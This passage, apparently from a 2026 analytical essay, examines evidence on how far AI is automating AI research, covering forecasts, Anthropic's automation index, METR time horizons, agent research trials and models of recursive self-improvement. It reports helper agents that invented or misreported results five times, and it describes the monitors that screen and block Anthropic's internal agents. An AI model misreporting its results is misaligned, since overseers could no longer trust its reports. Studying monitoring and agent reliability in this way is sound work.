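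For automated research, the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research matters more than the overall pace of which it is one component. This factor was well behind the scenario, but largely because the AI Futures Project had set the starting point too high. When the group published *AI 2027*, METR had not yet released a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The group later lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. It said in a reply to a reader that this arguably makes the grade too harsh. Other components are weak evidence about research. Company valuation, for example, went from 44% of the predicted pace to about on trend within a few months, as one of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

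In November, METR's report on Anthropic put the AI-driven speed-up ahead of the scenario, after it had previously lagged behind. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that less than three months earlier, the group's forecasting model had given a less than 4% chance of this much acceleration by November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the set. METR's estimate may be too high. If it is roughly right, the model's range was too narrow, and the range on the group's new forecast is probably too narrow as well.

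The group's dates have also moved in both directions. In January 2026 it expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, according to HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that in April Kokotajlo moved his own median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the whole group expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, and few forecasters do it so openly. But the group's dates can move by three years in ten months, so they are not accurate to the nearest quarter.

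Extending a constant pace also assumes that AI will not start to accelerate its own development, and the forecasters disagree about whether it will. If it does, a scenario running at 75% speed will not stay at 75%.

### Incentives on both sides

Companies reward the belief that AI research will soon be automated, while universities reward doubt about it. Moving every company forecast later and every academic forecast earlier would correct for this only if these incentives determine whether each group's forecasts are too early or too late.

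Anthropic is a counterexample. It was preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to make its progress sound dramatic. But METR compared the company's August risk report with private data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Companies also have reasons to understate their progress. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions from the METR report partly by arguing that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

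People inside a company can also exaggerate. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. Toner and colleagues add that companies may release information selectively to support a story that attracts investment.

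Outsiders can underestimate or overestimate AI progress because they lack information about unreleased models. Someone who looked only at released models in 2026 could reasonably conclude that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models changed that conclusion. He notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But outsiders can also imagine secret systems that don't exist. Most of the researchers Transformer interviewed in 2025 thought companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones.

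Reasoning about incentives can cause errors. Many of the AI Digest forecasters thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, for fear of scrutiny. This is one reason they underestimated the result by 20 percentage points.

A speaker's incentive to make a statement makes it less informative. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that automated research is near. An executive would announce that it is near with a probability of 90% if it were true and 80% if it were false, because the announcement helps the company either way. Hearing the announcement should raise the planner's estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If a disinterested expert would make the same announcement with a probability of 90% if it were true and 30% if it were false, hearing it should raise the estimate to 75%. The executive's incentive is a reason for the planner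 to stay closer to 50%, but not to go below it and conclude that automation is far away. Likewise, if an academic would express doubt whatever the evidence, the planner should discount that doubt but not treat it as a sign that automation is near.

METR is somewhere between the executive and the disinterested expert. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers also have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

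### Why the same evidence persuades both sides

Toner and colleagues concluded from their July 2025 workshop that more data may not settle the argument. The workshop was closed and lasted a day and a half, and they reported on it in January 2026. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits, and included Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts much slower change.

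Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off early. They often talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. Some thought each gain in automation would bring the next one sooner, so AI would overcome obstacles as they appeared. Others thought the tasks AI cannot do would limit how fast everything else could go. In a third picture, called the "expanding pie", AI keeps taking over tasks while researchers keep finding new ones that progress now depends on. Research could then become very fast and still need people.

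If a laboratory announced that AI had taken over another tenth of its work, people who expect automation to speed up and people who expect it to stall could both keep their view. The first group would expect AI to take over the rest faster, while the second would suspect that AI had taken the tasks that were easiest to describe and check, and that the laboratory was now closer to the point where automation stalls.

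The workshop's own example is computer use. In mid-2025 models were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard, which some people took as a sign of limited general intelligence and others blamed on clumsy software tools. The best score on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, rose from 24.5% around the start of 2025 to 72.6% at the end of the year. This counts against the view that computer use was a lasting obstacle. But OSWorld tests tasks such as duplicating slides, so a sceptic can reply that the hard part is still to come.

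Toner and colleagues still want better indicators, and propose several that a planner could follow:

| Indicator | What a rise or change would suggest |
|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take people months | AI can carry a whole project |
| Success on messy tasks, with vague goals or other people involved | Progress extends beyond work that a program can mark |
| Learning new facts and skills on the job | A weakness that sceptics stress is disappearing |
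| Share of computing power going to experiments that AI designed | Company leaders trust AI's research taste |
| New kinds of work for human researchers | People will remain necessary, as in the expanding pie |
| Gap between internal and released models | Companies are keeping their best research systems to themselves |
| Fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed training result | AI R&D itself is speeding up |

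Benchmarks can give early warning, because AI systems acquire an ability before companies rely on it, but benchmark tasks are neater than real ones. Signs from inside companies reflect real work but tend to come late. For instance, a company might sideline its researchers before its hiring figures change. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for generating research ideas or setting research strategy, and they warn that evidence of progress in these skills may appear only shortly before full automation.

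The group with three projects can avoid reading every result as confirmation by deciding in advance which results would change its dates. New kinds of human work are especially worth watching, because the optimists and those who expect the total amount of work to grow make different predictions about them.

### Combining the forecasts

A planner who combines forecasts should first check that they cover the same event under the same conditions. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI. He means systems capable of taking over the world, at a time when science is moving twice as fast as before. An automated researcher could exist years before that, so his date conflicts less than it seems to with a forecast of 2027. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technology allows. Companies may pause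 or governments may intervene, so a planner should move those dates somewhat later.

The planner should widen the range of dates. Ord's median is 2038, but he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he warns that uncertainty does not entitle anyone to pick the most convenient date. The group should therefore put some probability on an automated researcher arriving in 2027, some on the rest of the grant, and a substantial amount on the 2030s or later.

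Finally, agreement among forecasters who share data and colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones. In August, the AI Futures Project was reassured that its three methods agreed, but the same few people had guessed the inputs to all three. Kokotajlo used surveys of Anthropic staff to estimate how fast uplift grows, and partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. In November, the group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and nearly all of these methods started from METR's report or Anthropic's own figures.

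A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of *r* (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), their average is worth as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. Six people signed the AI Futures Project's November update. With Mowshowitz, that makes seven, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Recruiting a hundred more like them would never raise this above 1.25. Nobody knows the true correlation, but for people who read the same report and one another's work it is surely high.

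Suppose the group reads these seven people as giving a 75% chance of an automated researcher by the end of 2028. Clark gives 60% for a stricter event, and someone with Ord's outlook might give 15%. Averaging all nine forecasts yields 67%, while counting the seven as a single forecast yields 50%. The difference comes entirely from how many times the group counts a view that rests largely on one METR report.

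## How much AI research is done by AI now

The forecasts draw heavily on what a few companies report about their own work, so a planner needs to know what those reports measure. Some of the evidence concerns the share of research work that AI does, and some concerns what AI can do when tested or how much time it saves people. These kinds of evidence give very different impressions. Anthropic rated Claude as leading a quarter of its AI research in August 2026. That same summer, a Claude model spent six days on each of two research questions, and the researchers who set the questions rejected both papers.

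### Anthropic's index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. The index grades work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what work the problem needs, and develop, test and deploy a solution.

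In the experiment on whether a model learns faster from easy texts first, a researcher at AL3 asks Claude for the script that sorts the texts, checks it, then asks for the training code, and so on. At AL4, the researcher asks whether the order of the texts matters and later reads the answer. At AL5, the system thinks of the question itself, runs the experiment and changes how the company trains its next model.

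Anthropic placed its work on this scale by examining internal records, including Slack messages, with its own models as raters. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly another 64%. Anthropic found no area of work at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the March figure at 1%, so most of the rise came within five months.

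The 26% figure is uncertain, partly because "supervises" covers both a researcher who reads every line and one who only glances at the final chart. Claude models also judged how much Claude had contributed. Written records may favour agents too, because agents log everything they do, while a researcher may work out what to try next without recording it. The rise is more trustworthy than the level, because a constant bias in the raters would affect both months, and a jump from under 1% to 26% is hard to explain by bias alone.

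Outsiders had not audited the index when it came out. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic, in the same report as the index, repeated its plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. METR's researchers were already examining other data at the company. According to Infobae, staff told them that research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous AI contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Both statements are consistent with an index that shows nothing at AL5, but neither confirms the 26% figure.

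The number of agents makes close supervision difficult. In August, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out. In a month it made more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour. Project 3 would test whether the agents' research conclusions are correct, which neither system does.

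### Code, commits and hours

Anthropic also relied on its own count when it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code in May 2026. Lines of code are easier to count than research contributions but less useful for planning, because a researcher might need 50 lines to test an important idea and 5,000 to build an unused dashboard.

Two Anthropic economists and two outsiders, from MIT and the software company Atlassian, wrote an October report on staffing at Anthropic, though they relied on internal data and 17 interviews with employees. They found that engineers were making about five times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as six months earlier, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. They caution that more code is not necessarily better code.

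The hiring figures may be more convincing, because hiring the wrong people harms the company. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires after early 2025. In an April survey, around a third of the managers in machine learning said they were hiring less because of AI. Total technical hiring still grew, and the company had tripled in size within a year.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic first worked more hours than people did in March 2026, and that by August the agents employees were directing worked six hours for every human hour. These counts need care because agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for somebody to answer them. If the six hours include this waiting, the agents were active for only 1.2 of them. Employees also put more effort into managing agents, with setting up, directing and supervising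 AI rising from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

### Whether OpenAI has its research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern on time. It defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post cites no outside check of this claim.

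OpenAI's staff use agents heavily. At the start of the year, the median researcher by agent use used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

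Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI had far more computing power by then, so agents can't account for all of the increase. Fewer people were posting in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions for lack of demand. This is a small piece of evidence, but it is harder to explain without agents, since OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to.

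OpenAI sorted the text the agents produced by phase of research, using categories from Epoch AI that run from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating results. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text. This measure probably understates any help with planning, since a decision to drop a project can take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set its priorities and decide which results to pursue.

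The evidence that the agent succeeds is weaker than the announcement suggests. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over the preceding six months, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

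If an agent gets through each day of a three-day task without help half the time, and success on one day doesn't affect the chance of success on the next, it would complete the whole task unaided one time in eight. The real rate could be higher, since agents improved during the period, or lower, since OpenAI found that more complex tasks needed more steering.

OpenAI has plausibly met its own definition of an intern, which requires human direction but doesn't limit how much. It has not shown that it has an intern in the ordinary sense, someone who can take a task and return with a usable result a few days later.

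### Time horizons and their ceiling

The best-known measure from outside the companies is METR's time horizon. The first four values below come from METR's January 2026 table, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last two come from later measurements.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
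| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The growth in AI models' time horizons is far too large to be measurement error. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that the horizons of recent models doubled about every three and a half months, which is about tenfold a year.

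Estimates for individual models are much less certain. METR first gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range extending beyond 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In January, METR put the same model at 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, it corrected its method, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

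The shape of METR's curve explains why the estimates move so easily. The agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 80%, the original horizon of Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes. Since its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, *b* must be about 0.58, a shallow curve. Opus 4.5 would be 90% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes, but it would still complete 22% of tasks that take a person a full working week.

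When the curve is this shallow, a small change in the results changes the horizon a lot. Suppose METR gives an agent ten tasks that each take a person five hours. If the agent completes five, its horizon is five hours. Completing one more would double its horizon to ten hours, because the success rate on this curve falls from 60% to 50% when task length doubles.

METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because few tasks in its suite are long enough to test the newest models. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate from shorter tasks to estimate the length at which the agent's success rate would fall to 50%. It therefore reported "at least" 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Globaia gives roughly 17 hours for April 2026, with the same warning. In June, METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. Planners can conclude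 that the best agents now complete many well-specified tasks of a day or two, but they cannot tell from this series whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026.

### Two research questions, six days each

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents manage without the clear specifications and automatic scores of METR's tasks. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

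The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers. Acceptance is weak evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. Producing a paper with AI is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the one that gets in.

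One of the two questions was how the personas that language models take on are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to design a detector that flags when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike those it was built on. For instance, a model built on loan applications from one city might fail on those from another.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for specialised chips, its own computer and access to the open web. Each could start other agents to help and ask several AI reviewing tools for comments on its drafts. People intervened to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

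The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The human authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and they found a few minor results interesting.

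Both papers failed as research. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on the detector scored 1. The reviewers objected mainly to how the agents had chosen their data and experiments, and to conclusions that did not follow from them. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a handful of signals from inside the model without success.

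According to the logs, both agents started with an ambitious idea, tested it on data that were too few or too artificial to show whether it worked, and dropped it when the test failed. The detector agent discarded all six of its approaches within fourteen hours and never tried another. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, a reviewer of the persona paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

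The agents put their drafts through about fifteen rounds of their own AI review, and none was accepted. The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

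The AI reviewers' performance is limited evidence that they can judge papers. A tool that correctly rejects bad papers could save a group like the one with Project 3 a lot of work, but both papers here were bad, so a tool that rejects everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which kind of tool they had.

They did not find the agents faking results to make a paper look better. Helper agents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five.

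Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to see whether the earlier problems came from the model or its software. This agent improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset to test its ideas on. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test one properly. Its experiments were again too small to settle the question, and it made no new contribution.

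Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the researchers who ran the study disclose that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The agents had days to work, while people had months, but the agents left half their budget unused, so more time would probably not have helped them much.

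A more important limitation is that Kirgis and colleagues could not use Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. By October, Anthropic's staff were working with unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Repeating the study with these models could give a different result.

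Kirgis and colleagues also do not know how much of AI companies' progress depends on open-ended questions. If most of it comes from improving known scores, as in Project 1, agents could fail every shadow evaluation and still do much of the work behind that progress.

### Time saved

People who use AI are poor judges of how much time it saves them. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, which was mostly an editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

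The slowdown no longer applies to current models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour, and its successors exceed 16 hours. But newer models don't correct people's misjudgment of how AI affects their speed. Nate Rush of METR told IBM that the study could not explain the gap between perceived and measured speed.

METR then found that it could no longer run the trial in the same way. Some programmers expected so much from AI that they declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 may also have deterred people. Programmers also withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR (2026) concluded in February that its new estimate of the time saved was probably a lower bound. For example, if AI saves 10% of the time on eight tasks and 80% on two others, the average saving is 24%, but METR would measure only 10% if programmers withheld those two.

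Larger studies measure programmers' output. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes, were at 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

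Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. The 12-fold gain in their October polls was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these polls little weight. In May, it had reviewed an earlier survey of the company's staff and found that the results provided little evidence, because of the sample size, the way the company had framed the questions, and the difficulty of answering such surveys accurately (METR, 2026). The programmers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about one and a half. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their true gain would be about eightfold. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same size when people direct a dozen agents instead of using one assistant.

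Anthropic reported that it was producing eight times as much code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, argues that its research output need not have risen nearly as much, though he notes that others at METR disagree. A reader commenting on his post describes a simple case in which researchers spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and every result needs both in fixed proportion. If code became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as many results, which would need only twice as much code. So either extra code can replace some of the other work, for example by letting a researcher try five versions instead of thinking hard about one, or much of the new code has little value.

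### From share to speed

Converting AI's share of the work directly into a speed-up is unreliable, because two figures from the same company give results that differ by a factor of almost four. If Claude writes 80% of the code and people write as much as before, total output is five times as high. If Claude leads 26% of the research and people spend no time on that part, the other 74% takes 74% of the time, so the research goes 1.35 times as fast.

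The index can't settle the matter even with its levels. Suppose its percentages represent the time the work would take without AI. People do 10% as before. On the 26% that Claude leads, they spend a fifth of the old time on supervision. The result then depends on the remaining 64%, on which Claude collaborates:

| Effect of AI on the collaborative work | Speed of all the human work together |
|---|---|
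| Takes 19% longer, as in METR's 2025 trial | 1.1 times |
| Takes as long as before | 1.3 times |
| Goes 1.5 times as fast | 1.7 times |
| Goes twice as fast | 2.1 times |
| Goes three times as fast | 2.7 times |

Anthropic would publish the same 26% in all five cases. The first case is unlikely with current models, but the index alone can't rule it out. The table also leaves out time spent waiting for computing power. The percentages may include work that nobody would have done without AI, such as a fifth robustness check or a chart for a single meeting, which raises AI's share without saving any time.

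The evidence is more consistent about which research work AI now does. AI does much of the execution, but people still decide what is worth doing and whether the result is any good. OpenAI's agents produce very little high-level planning, Anthropic found nothing at AL5, and the agents in the shadow evaluations ran experiments competently but chose them badly. These findings roughly agree even though the companies have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do and some of Kirgis's colleagues have staked their reputations on doubting it.

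The size of the saving is much less certain, so the group with three projects would do better to measure its own than to use a company's estimate. For a few weeks, it could flip a coin to decide whether to use AI on each task, and record the hours people spend on each, including time spent checking the agents' work. It would need to include the tasks that everyone would hate to do without AI, because leaving out such tasks weakened METR's later study.

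## Whether automated research would speed up AI progress

If AI took over most AI research, the group with three projects would still need to know how much faster AI would improve. At 1.5 times the present pace, three years' worth of progress would happen during its two-year grant, and the group could treat AI as a better assistant and plan much as it does now. At ten times the present pace, twenty years' worth would happen during the grant, and the models the group chose to study in the first month would be badly out of date by the third month.

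People who agree on how much of the research AI will do can still disagree about whether it would speed up AI progress, because they differ over which tasks would remain for people, the supply of chips, and how quickly good ideas run out.

### The tasks that remain

By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *m* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*m*)

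times as fast. When 80% of the work becomes ten times as fast, the result is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if that 80% took no time at all, research would go only five times as fast.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share goes ten times as fast | Overall speed if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
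| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Automating the last few per cent of research raises the limit on the speed-up most. Going from 50% to 80% raises it from 2 to 5 times, while going from 95% to 99% raises it from 20 to 100 times. A laboratory could automate a little more every year with modest gains, then speed up a great deal once agents learned the last difficult tasks. Modest gains so far are therefore a poor guide to the effect of full automation.

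The same arithmetic applies to AI models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI is good at improving. Suppose each uses half of the computing power. Making that one ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55%, a gain of 1.8 times, and further work on it can't bring the gain above two times. Some algorithms also have a limit of their own. For example, a program that already runs at half of the maximum speed a chip allows can become at most twice as fast.

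In both cases AI progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. If agents suddenly solved half of Project 1, the group would learn something about efficiency research but little about how long the growth spurt would last.

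### When the chips are already busy

AI experiments need many chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of its models.

Economists describe such a situation with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. One common form is

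*Y* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *Y* is the pace of research, *L* is the amount of labour and *E* is the number of experiments that the chips can run, all equal to 1 today. The number *ρ* determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), which is low when labour is of little use without chips. Here is what happens to the pace of research if labour grows and the chips stay the same:

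| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | No limit |

The equal weights are only for illustration. Unlimited labour gives a limited gain with any weights, as long as *σ* is below 1. In the first row, researchers soon have nothing to do except plan experiments they cannot run.

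Nobody knows which row describes AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate *σ* from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive and would like companies to give randomly chosen teams extra labour or extra chips. An easier method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The group could ask itself the same question about each project. If doubling its staff would barely speed up Project 1 because the experiments would have to wait for the same chips, then free AI labour would barely speed it up either.

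The limit can rise because *E* counts experiments, not chips. If a better algorithm cuts the computing power needed for each experiment to a quarter, the same chips can run four times as many experiments, and the limit in the first row rises from 2 to 8. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson rely on this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They point out that if algorithms improved until a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

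Small experiments can mislead, though, and the most valuable ideas may only work at scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) in which training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, a better algorithm helps only on a large enough computer. Automated researchers could then find many excellent algorithms and still have to wait for a data centre large enough to use them.

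### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Leibowich and colleagues asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced each of their colleagues, with every copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives 900 times the labour. This number is more plausible given Eth and Davidson's calculation that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. In the scenario, the supply of computing power kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies used none of the chips meant for experiments.

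In the interviews reported in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), each interviewee took one of their own projects that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much sooner the copies would have finished it. They then did the same for three, ten and thirty years of progress in the whole field. They thought AI progress might go between 2 and 20 times as fast, but stressed how unsure they were.

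So 900 times the labour might only double the pace. Most interviewees said this was because experiments take time to run, and one said that experiments were already waiting in a queue. In the table above, 900 times the labour multiplies the pace by 2 if *σ* is 0.5, by about 8 if it is 0.8, and by 30 if it is 1. The comparison is rough, because the number of chips kept increasing in the interviewees' scenario, but their estimates span a similar range.

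The interviewees disagreed mainly about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. Fixing coding errors would save less computing time than one might expect, because researchers find most of them in small runs before they start a large one. One interviewee also counted experiments that turned out to answer the wrong question as bugs, and avoiding all bugs in this broader sense would save a great deal.

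They also disagreed about how much AI could speed up progress by choosing better experiments. One thought people already chose well and noisy results left little room to do better. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, in which case a system that picked more of these could make much faster progress on the same budget. Agents chose experiments badly in tests by Kirgis and colleagues in 2026, so this benefit is still hypothetical.

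Small experiments would gain the most from extra labour, since writing the code costs more than running it, but their results may not hold for larger models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned language models into useful assistants, works on GPT-3 but may do nothing for its much smaller predecessors, so a company that had tested it only on small models might have dropped it. Fine-tuning, and building the software that gives a model tools and splits up its tasks, need few chips at any scale. One interviewee said that a lack of talent held back fine-tuning more than a lack of computing power, so companies would probably do much more of it with extra labour.

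The five interviewees came from the interviewers' own professional networks, so they are not a representative sample. Leibowich and colleagues think the interviewees' views are closest to those of researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews also took place before coding agents became useful. Unlike the copies in the scenario, real agents are much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. The reasoning about chips has held up better than the figures.

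### How progress could feed on itself

A pace of 2 to 20 times today's would be a single jump. With recursive self-improvement, the pace could keep rising.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the idea with one automated researcher that writes a paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers because the easy ideas are gone, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, and progress keeps slowing.

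If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling takes one and a half months and the third takes just over one. All later doublings, however many, would in theory happen within the first eight months. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last.

The general model, in the notation that Ord uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is

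d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI gets out of a given set of chips. d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* improves, *R* is the amount of research effort, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. The exponent *β* is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as software improves.

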